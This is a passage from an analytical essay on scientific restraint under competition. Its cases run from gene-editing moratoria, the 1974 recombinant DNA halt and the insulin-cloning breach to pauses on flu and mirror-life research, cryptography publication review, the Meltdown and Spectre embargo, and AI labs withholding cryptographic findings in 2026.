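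Developers of a dangerous technology likewise often don't know how far they can go before something goes badly wrong. Barrett and Dannenberg cite earlier work in which uncertainty about the size of the loss had no effect on cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it. Research that shows where the danger begins may therefore strengthen a commitment more than research that shows how bad a disaster would be. An AI company's promise to stop at a dangerous capability is similarly fragile if its tests cannot show whether a model has reached it. The size of the loss still matters in theory. If each player stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the limit on the range would double to about 31.6 chips, and joint restraint would become stable in two of the three versions in which it failed.

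Real rivals may find cooperation harder than these players did. The experimenters gave everyone in a group the same odds, whereas developers form their own views, and optimistic developers may think the threshold is far away or does not exist. A generous player could also make up for a selfish one by buying more chips, which is impossible when one person's act is enough to cause the harm.

### Editing the genes of future children

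Heritable genome editing is such a case. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to descendants. By 2015, biologists could edit genes much more accurately and efficiently than before, using techniques that came from research on how bacteria fight viruses. That December, the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held a summit on the subject in Washington.

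The summit's organizing committee supported laboratory research on embryos but opposed using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Its statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the relevant safety and effectiveness questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee also required regulatory oversight, judged that no proposed use yet qualified, and recommended revisiting the question regularly. It left regulation to each nation and did not explain how to recognize a consensus.

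On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father carried HIV, and He said he had removed the "doorway" through which the virus enters cells. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, HIV specialists immediately objected that doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his children without gene editing.

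Three days later, He defended himself at a second summit in Hong Kong. According to a transcript of his answers by Pang (2018), he said the technology could help millions of families with inherited diseases or exposure to infections. The Virginia Gazette (2018) quoted him as saying that his job was to share his knowledge and then "let society decide what it should do in the next step." The 2015 statement had instead put society's agreement before any birth.

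Hundreds of Chinese scientists signed letters condemning the work as "crazy", and the authorities opened investigations. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, the Chinese government charged He with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison.

The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also condemned the experiment, citing an inadequate medical reason, a poor design, a failure to protect the research subjects and a lack of transparency. The committee thought clinical trials were still too risky, but it wanted standards that would eventually permit them, and it concluded that it was time to define a "translational pathway" toward such trials.

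Other scientists wanted an explicit halt. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes the 2019 *Nature* article in which Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called for a moratorium on heritable editing. They still supported laboratory research on embryos and editing patients' own cells, which does not affect their descendants. The experts were divided, since Lander had helped write the 2015 statement and Charpentier had developed the editing tool CRISPR with Jennifer Doudna, who sat on the 2018 committee that asked for a path to trials.

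The disagreement continued for years. In *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a medical ethicist looked back on five years of international moratorium, although the *Nature* article had only proposed one. The ethicist argued that even colleagues who would allow future trials under certain criteria were too strict and would stifle a science with great potential benefits.

### The companies and the ten-year call

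From 2025, several companies openly pursued heritable editing. In June, Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, was raising money for work intended to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits. In August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company she later named Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to publicly announce plans to create gene-edited babies, which American regulations prohibit. Tie told NPR that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions." Undark (2026) named a third company with similar ambitions, Preventive.

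Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, which Tie blamed on a conflict between its founders. Her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, told WIRED that she and Tie had disagreed about a separately governed Cayman Islands entity of the same name, which she thought had undermined the company's transparency (*Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*). Tie immediately started another company, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States under an independent ethics board. By late September it was testing its technique on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

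Meanwhile, in May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), its American counterpart and an industry alliance called for a much longer wait, a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence that such editing is safe, the small number of cases that would need it as other treatments improved, and the absence of ethical consensus. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* pointed out, and the start-ups had not promised to follow it. Its supporters probably gave up little by making it, since most cell and gene therapies treat existing patients.

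The three organizations repeated their position in November 2025 in response to reports about the companies. In June 2026, ISCT noted news coverage of research in which base editing, a more precise technique, corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others. That August, Smith and Hunt (2026) renewed the call in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, again citing unproven safety and a lack of medical need.

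### Rivalry, judgment and loose wording

He's wish to be first probably played a part. MIT Technology Review described him as an ambitious scientist out to "score a controversial first", and compared him with Junjiu Huang, whose experiments on human embryos had caused an outcry in 2015. WABE's *Gene-Editing Scientist's 'Actions Are A Product Of Modern China'* describes an earlier video in which He boasted of having shocked the world with a machine. This suggests that he wanted credit, but it doesn't show that he was racing a particular competitor or feared that someone else was about to do the experiment.

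His decision resembles the unilateralist's curse more closely. Scientists almost universally thought the experiment premature, and one who disagreed went ahead. However, the model assumes that this person made an honest mistake, and He's conduct makes it hard to believe his mistake was entirely honest. According to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, he did not adequately report his animal experiments or the unintended changes in the embryos. He also offered the parents treatment, care and allowances worth $40,000, which may have clouded their judgment. Even if he sincerely believed the benefits outweighed the risks, his secrecy kept him from hearing objections that might have changed his mind.

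Part of the wider disagreement is moral rather than factual. In the model, the act has one true value, which better evidence would help everyone estimate. Safety trials could settle whether an edit causes unwanted mutations, but not whether parents should be free to enhance their children or how much weight to give the resulting inequality. People who differ on the last two questions may keep disagreeing however much evidence they share, so they would need a rule about who decides.

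The loose wording of the 2015 conditions explains little of what He did. Nobody could seriously have claimed a broad societal consensus in 2018, and his own remarks left society's decision for later. The wording leaves today's companies more room for interpretation. Origin wants to prove that the benefits of its technique outweigh the risks, which is close to the first condition, and a company can gather that evidence itself. There is still no agreed test for the second condition, broad societal consensus. A ten-year halt is easier to interpret, but Smith and Hunt also want it to last until robust ethical and legal frameworks are in place, so people could still argue about when it should end.

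For now, the law constrains the companies more than any of these statements do. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical account, reports that Tie hopes to get around the federal prohibition through state "Right to Try" laws. The title of Kleeman's (2026) Guardian interview, *'There is no way to stop this'*, is a quotation from Tie. That belief can turn a disagreement into a race, because someone who thinks edited babies are inevitable will expect restraint to change only who makes them first.

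## Temporary halts in biology, and what replaced them

When molecular biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, they also asked for a meeting to reconsider it and a committee to write the rules that would follow. No one is known to have broken that halt. By contrast, biologists have never agreed on how a halt to heritable genome editing would end.

Laboratories give up less by keeping a temporary halt than a permanent one. Suppose two equal laboratories are competing for a discovery worth 100, so each can expect 50. A halt of a few months delays the prize and reduces its value by 5 percent, so each can now expect 47.5. A laboratory that secretly works through the halt raises its chance of winning to 80 percent and gets the prize without delay, so it can expect 80. It gains 32.5 by cheating, and an expected penalty of that size would deter it. If the halt is permanent,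 a laboratory that keeps it gets nothing from the discovery, while one that breaks it has no competition and gets the full 100. The penalty would then have to be about three times as large. Extending a temporary halt also increases the temptation to cheat, because a longer delay further reduces the prize's value and gives a cheating laboratory a longer head start.

In the repeated games described earlier, a known end undermined cooperation because nobody could punish a breach in the last round. But scientists still need grants, journals and colleagues after a halt ends, so others can still punish them for breaching it. A successor rule also helps, because scientists then know the terms on which they can resume.

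### The halt of 1974

The 1974 halt grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg of Stanford University had already abandoned. As Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Berg suggested in 1970 that his student Janet Mertz join a monkey virus to a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, an instructor, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might spread harmful genes and telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment.

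By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, were splicing genes into bacteria using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists who requested plasmids were planning the same kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. Scientists at a conference that summer had asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

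*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. It asked only for caution in experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria.

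They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting for early the following year. They set no date for lifting the halt, but everyone knew from the planned meeting when to expect a decision. The eleven signers included Boyer and Cohen, who had as much to gain from continuing as anyone.

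Many scientists protested the halt, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan also found no known violations. But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Berg's organizing committee invited 150 people, 60 of them from abroad. The participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions suited to the danger, such as secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. On the day the meeting ended, seven months after the letter appeared, the new NIH committee adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded research.

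NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They specified which laboratories and plasmids scientists could use for each kind of experiment, and researchers could not use a new plasmid until NIH had certified it. Universities that took NIH money for such work had to comply, so the restraint was no longer purely voluntary. For example, NIH withheld gene-splicing grants for five months from Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who called the dangers "imaginary", while it investigated missing paperwork. The investigators concluded that his experiments had followed the rules.

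### The race for the insulin gene

The first serious breach came within a year of the guidelines. Several teams were trying to clone the rat insulin gene by inserting it into bacteria that would copy it. Nobody had yet cloned a mammalian gene, and a method that worked for rats might lead to human insulin for diabetics. William Rutter and Howard Goodman led the San Francisco group, Walter Gilbert led a rival team at Harvard, and another team was working at the City of Hope hospital in California. Cook-Deegan describes scientists working around the clock as they neared such a goal, while the NIH committee that reviewed plasmids met every three months.

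By January 1977, NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian DNA. The San Francisco group preferred a new one, pBR322, which researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed to be easier to use and less likely to spread between bacteria. The NIH committee provisionally approved it in mid-January but wanted more data before the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, heard about the approval by telephone and began using the plasmid, apparently without knowing that approval and certification were different steps.

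At a meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and his colleagues learned of their mistake. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. By then Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene. Later that month Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science. They agreed that the group would destroy the clones and that Rutter would not formally report the breach. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March.

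NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later, the group submitted a paper to *Science* that described the insulin gene and named pMB9 as the plasmid they had used. Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the earlier work. NIH certified pBR322 in July, after tests showed it was among the safest plasmids available, which meant that the forbidden experiment had been less risky than permitted ones.

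The breach became public that September, when Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. Cambridge, Harvard's home city, had banned some of this research until early 1977, which may have slowed the Harvard group. The Senate held a hearing in November, but the university and NIH took no further action.

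The university later sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patent. In 1995 the federal judge in that case found that the group had knowingly continued the forbidden work and that the published data had come from pBR322. The researchers had destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA. The judge relied partly on an analysis by Gilbert, the group's old rival, but Ullrich himself agreed that one of the sequences was very unlikely to have turned up twice by chance.

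The judge also found that commercial interests had driven the continued work. Goodman contacted Lilly on 9 March 1977 and met representatives of Genentech, a young biotechnology company, three days later. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

The judge ruled the patent unenforceable, partly because nobody could know whether the group would have been first if it had followed the rules. In 1997 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed that ruling. It held that breaking NIH's rules would not have mattered to a patent examiner, so the breach itself carried no penalty under patent law. The university still lost its claims against Lilly because the patent described the rat gene but did not adequately describe the human one.

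To follow the rules, Ullrich would have had to wait three months after the committee's January meeting to use pMB9, or nearly six to use pBR322. Both waits were shorter than the seven-month halt that biologists had apparently kept in 1974. Confusion about certification explains why he started, but not why the work continued after 4 February. By then the group was within weeks of a major discovery, when scientists have the most to lose if a rival publishes first.

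NIH punished a later violation much more severely. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put spliced DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Four outside experts had judged the experiment premature, and Cline had told both patients that he would not use spliced DNA. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan knew of no violations of the guidelines besides Cline's and the one in San Francisco. The San Francisco group endangered no patients, but the contrast also suggests that a breach is punished less severely when an official agrees to handle it quietly.

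### Why companies complied, and why the rules loosened

The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, but Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed them voluntarily. At first many scientists feared the hazards. They also came to see that a breach could damage public trust and threaten the whole field. In March 1977 Congress was considering two bills to regulate gene splicing, and members introduced fourteen more over the next few years. A company that ignored the guidelines could have made a stricter law more likely. Patents may have been another reason to comply. Judging by his note, Goodman believed that work with an uncertified plasmid would be awkward to patent.

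Complying was also tolerable for companies because the guidelines let them pursue valuable products. But breaches by companies would have been even harder to discover than breaches by universities, so the companies' good record is less certain.

The threat of legislation faded as evidence grew that accidents were unlikely to cause serious harm. Scientists showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. NIH added nonscientists to its committee, and biologists lobbied hard against new laws. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the San Francisco breach might have led to a stricter law if it had come out that spring, so the delay in reporting it probably also helped the scientists.

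NIH adapted its guidelines as knowledge improved. Cook-Deegan suspects that more scientists would have broken them if they had been more burdensome or less flexible. It is one thing for racers to hold their positions for a few laps, he wrote, but "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine." The guidelines were still in place half a century after the halt ended. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce the requirements for low-risk work.

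### The narrow question at Asilomar

The main criticism of Asilomar is that scientists defined the risk narrowly to keep control. Most participants were molecular biologists. They discussed how to prevent laboratory accidents, their own area of expertise, and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. When the Academy held a public meeting on the subject in 1977, the mayor of Cambridge complained that nobody had invited him and asked who would control the research. In 1980, leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations wrote to President Carter that no government body was adequately overseeing genetic engineering or addressing its fundamental ethical questions. The lobbying against legislation and Stetten's quiet handling of the San Francisco breach give this criticism some support.

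Asilomar's defenders can reply that experiments could answer the narrow question of whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and that the results gave NIH a reason to relax the rules. NIH also later opened its reviews to nonscientists, held them in public and considered the ethics of gene therapy.

Research on human fetuses and embryos raised moral questions that experiments could not settle. In 1974, Congress suspended federal research on living fetuses before or after abortion until a national commission reported. The commission recommended allowing most fetal research under certain conditions, with a board to review exceptions such as research on in vitro fertilization. The board dissolved in 1980 after losing its budget, which left no one to approve exceptions. The temporary restriction became an indefinite ban on federal funding for research that needed the board's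 approval.

Scientists with federal grants generally obeyed the ban, while private clinics kept working on in vitro fertilization. In 1988 Congress's technology advisers concluded that the government had given up its most direct way to influence the field. The critics are right that Asilomar left the hardest questions unanswered, but a halt that waited for answers might never have ended, and private companies could have done the work without agreed rules.

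### The bird flu pause

By 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. That December, the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals. They said in a letter quoted by The Independent that the pause would give organizations and governments time to find solutions. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) found only one American precedent for suspending biomedical research, the halt of 1974.

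The signers extended the pause because no rule was ready to replace it on the planned end date. It lasted about a year, six times as long as planned. The attempt to withhold the details failed much sooner, because both papers were in print by late June. As Butler (2012) noted in *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw*, they described how to make the viruses.

Researchers then disagreed about when to resume. After almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that scientists whose governments and institutions had approved their safety arrangements should resume, because the work was essential for preparing for a pandemic. Others feared that an accidental release would become more likely as more laboratories took up the research. In January 2013 the researchers announced the end of the pause in the letter *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They accepted that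 the work carried risks but argued that its benefits were greater, because a virus able to spread between mammals might also emerge in nature.

So the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when the pause would end. The pause also set them back less than a delay of that length normally would, because Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their main results and were postponing only further work. A rival could no longer beat them to the original discovery.

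### What the US government put in its place

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014. It stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with existing funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted three times as long as the scientists' own. The government lifted it in December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a procedure for reviewing proposals for such experiments before funding them.

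President Trump started another halt with an executive order in May 2025. NIH followed with instructions to terminate or suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain experiments that give a pathogen harmful new abilities. The replacement policy was approved more than a year later, on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The new policy replaced a 2024 policy that had relied on reviewing risky research.

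The new policy bans federal funding for seven categories of research, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). These include making pathogens more transmissible, helping them evade the immune system and recreating extinct ones such as the 1918 influenza virus. An independent board will now review proposals that might fall into these categories, instead of the funding agencies themselves. Violators can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life science grants for up to five years.

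Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed rules, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Forty projects the government had halted in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, were to stay suspended. A funder can extend a halt without the researchers' agreement, but researchers who halt voluntarily cannot force one another to continue.

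Scientists disagree about whether the new rules will work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favors tighter control, thought they could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials applied them. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research, but a government working group will consider how to manage that research.

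### Mirror life, while nobody is close

These cases help test whether restraint is easy while nobody is close to a result. Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules, is the clearest example of restraint long before a discovery. Many biological molecules could exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things generally use only one. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that building a bacterium from the opposite forms could become possible in the next 10 to 30 years.

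In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several scientists who once pursued mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should make them. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell before she studied the risks and changed course. In slides for the National Academies, proponents of the warning also opposed any work on key technologies if the work was intended to make mirror life possible.

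Some immunologists were less certain of the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's criticism that the warning had paid too little attention to the immune system's ability to respond and to the many drugs that might help. The slides had already addressed part of this objection. New drugs might work, but they would be extremely difficult to get to everyone during a pandemic and could not plausibly protect wild plants and animals.

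Support for restraint has grown since the warning, but most agreements have been cautious. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless convincing evidence emerges that the dangers would not be severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The American policy of July 2026 goes further by barring federal funding for mirror life research, though Huxiu reported that no government had yet passed a law against it.

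Scientists have given up relatively little by stepping back from mirror life, because its benefits are distant and no rival is about to succeed. Distance doesn't explain the 1974 halt, because several groups already had the tools and were planning the experiments. They stopped for a few months, with a meeting already planned, and could continue much of their other work. In 1977 the San Francisco group faced a shorter wait but broke the rules when it was close to the result. Being close to a discovery makes restraint harder, but scientists may still accept a short wait if they know how it will end.

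Scientists may eventually be able to create mirror life. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisers warned that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, BBC Science Focus reported. Further progress could make the work cheaper and allow more people to attempt it. The 2025 appeal did not settle who would decide whether new research had made mirror life safe enough, so a team close to success might decide for itself.

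## Withholding results that others can find: cryptography

The biologists who paused gene splicing and flu research agreed not to do certain experiments. A publication embargo restricts only the results, so its protection ends when someone outside it makes the same discovery, which its members cannot prevent. This problem is especially serious in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, because a flaw in a code is a mathematical fact that anyone with enough skill can find. The fission physicists of 1940, by contrast, could assume that nobody would build a bomb without uranium and a large industrial program.

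### How long a secret can last

Suppose n searchers outside the embargo are working independently to find the same result, and each finds it at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that the result stays secret for t years is then e^(−nλt), and the expected time until someone finds it is 1/(nλ) years. If a lone searcher would take 20 years on average, the first of ten would find it in an average of two years, and the first of a hundred in about ten weeks.

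People inside the embargo can also leak the secret. If k people know it and each leaks it at a rate of μ per year, the secret's expected life falls to 1/(nλ + kμ). With ten searchers outside and 50 insiders who each have a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the expected life is one year instead of two.

These rates rarely stay constant, because tools improve and related work gives new clues. A secret that outsiders find at a combined rate of 0.1 per year has an even chance of lasting 6.9 years. If that rate doubles every year, the secret has an even chance of lasting about 2.5 years. Members of an embargo may not notice when the embargo stops protecting anyone, since a hostile government that found the result would also keep quiet.

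British intelligence developed public-key cryptography in the 1970s and kept it secret. The technique lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. According to *nsam 160*, a Columbia University web page, James Ellis of Britain's communications security agency had the idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks invented a version of the system now called RSA in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced RSA a year later. The idea had therefore stayed secret for about six years and RSA for about four. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier 1998), the British did not reveal their work until December 1997, so for the last two decades their secrecy hid only the fact that they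 had been first.

### The NSA and the academics, 1977 to 1982

The Stanford work alarmed the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the agency feared that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in the codes they already used, or learn how to attack American codes. It also feared that new ideas could shorten the life of equipment already in service, some of which dated from shortly after the Second World War.

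In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium with several cryptography papers, including some by Hellman and his students. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to warn that presenting them might expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that year, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

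His legal theory was plausible. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials have used export controls to restrict what academics present at open scientific meetings inside the United States, arguing that foreigners might be listening.

The government used its formal powers in two other cases. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not say why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted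 both orders in 1978.

Inman then tried to influence research through its funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research, had agreed to show the NSA any proposals on cryptography but reserved the right to make its own decisions. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of proposals from Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security, and he suggested that both men approach the NSA for funding instead. The NSF funded them anyway. Adleman's grant required him to submit potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and negotiated different terms.

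The two sides looked for a compromise in the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because none of them had sought a security clearance and they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

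Under the system they recommended, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to journals. It would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

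Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary system might be the first step toward a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It raised concerns about only two, and the parties settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Authors therefore gave up very little by taking part, which probably explains much of the cooperation. The agency still worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, because journals reviewed papers at the same time as the agency did. An author with such a paper would also have had the most to gain from publishing at once. The early record shows that researchers will submit to review when they lose little by it, but no such paper had yet come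 up for review.

### The Xerox paper

A more serious test came in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the Stanford students whose work was on the 1977 program, was by then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and had written a paper on encrypting data quickly with ordinary software instead of special hardware. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that, according to Xerox executives, the NSA had reviewed Merkle's paper and preferred that they not publish it. The agency said it had no record of a review.

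Xerox did not publish, but Merkle had already given copies to colleagues for comment. One of them passed the paper to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on Usenet, an early computer network. Gilmore wrote in his post, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. He added, "Happily, however, I do not sell anything to the NSA." Xerox denied that pressure from the agency had influenced its decision.

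If Gilmore was right, Xerox held back because it feared losing future business, but the NSA had no such leverage over him. He also faced little legal risk. The paper was unclassified, he offered printed copies to anyone for $10 so that the paper would count as published and escape export controls, and Xerox chose not to sue. Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with the release.

Xerox had distributed the paper for months before the NSA heard of it, so an unknown number of copies were already in circulation when the embargo began, and nobody needed to rediscover the results. The review system continued after the episode. The NSA said that it approved about 93 percent of the papers it received, and Markoff reported that many universities and companies cooperated, though some mathematicians refused on principle.

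### Embargoes on software flaws

Computer companies now routinely keep a different kind of embargo, often with their direct competitors. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a product tells its maker privately. The two agree on a date to announce the flaw, by which the maker should have a fix ready. If several companies' products share the flaw, the companies all work toward the same date.

An embargo works largely because it ends on a fixed date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gave makers 90 days before it published. A secret with an expected life of two years has an 88 percent chance of lasting 90 days, but only a 37 percent chance of lasting two years. The deadline also prevents a company from using the embargo to postpone a repair indefinitely. The researcher still gets credit for the discovery after a few months.

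If one company announces the flaw before the others are ready, attackers can use it against every product that still lacks a fix, possibly including that company's own. The companies are therefore in an assurance game. But a company that has already protected its customers, or whose products were never vulnerable, has less to lose from an early announcement.

Finally, the same people deal with each other repeatedly, and a party that undermines one embargo may get less warning of the next flaw. In 2017 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef found a weakness in the system that protects Wi-Fi networks. As a compromise, he let the makers of the OpenBSD operating system release their fix early. He later regretted this because others could have worked out the flaw by studying the fix. He said that in future he would notify OpenBSD closer to the end of an embargo. Punishing a party with later notice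 endangers outsiders much less than punishing it by abandoning safety precautions would.

The NSA's arrangement with academics had few of these advantages. A sensitive paper had no fixed release date, so its author might never receive credit. The two sides also disagreed about what the public needed protection from. The agency wanted to keep reading foreign messages, while Gilmore and others thought better codes would make everyone's computers safer.

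### How the Meltdown and Spectre embargo ended

The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers, lasted unusually long. The flaws could let one program read another's data. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Repairs required work from many companies, including the rivals Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google. The companies planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report.

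In the meantime, two more teams, one at Graz University of Technology in Austria and one at the German company Cyberus Technology, discovered Meltdown independently, and a group around the cryptographer Paul Kocher discovered Spectre. They reported their findings to the makers and joined the embargo. The secret survived rediscovery because the new finders knew whom to tell and had good reason to wait. In the formula above, a searcher who reports a discovery privately then counts toward k, the people who know, instead of n, the people looking.

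The preparations for the repair exposed the secret instead. Linux is an operating system whose code is public, so its developers had to change a central part of it in full view. Observers noticed the unusual haste and began to guess why. In late December an AMD engineer asked the developers to exempt his company's chips, which were not vulnerable to Meltdown, and his brief explanation strongly hinted at the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel's chips had a serious flaw. Google and the other companies published the next day, six days early.

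By then the embargo had held for 216 days, long enough for the largest companies to prepare much of their response. Smaller companies and other organizations outside the embargo had no advance warning. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke. Telling more organizations earlier would have left fewer unprepared but increased the chance of a leak.

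### The discoveries of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they too were withholding results. Their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" in the preceding months while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

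The companies did not say which systems were affected. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

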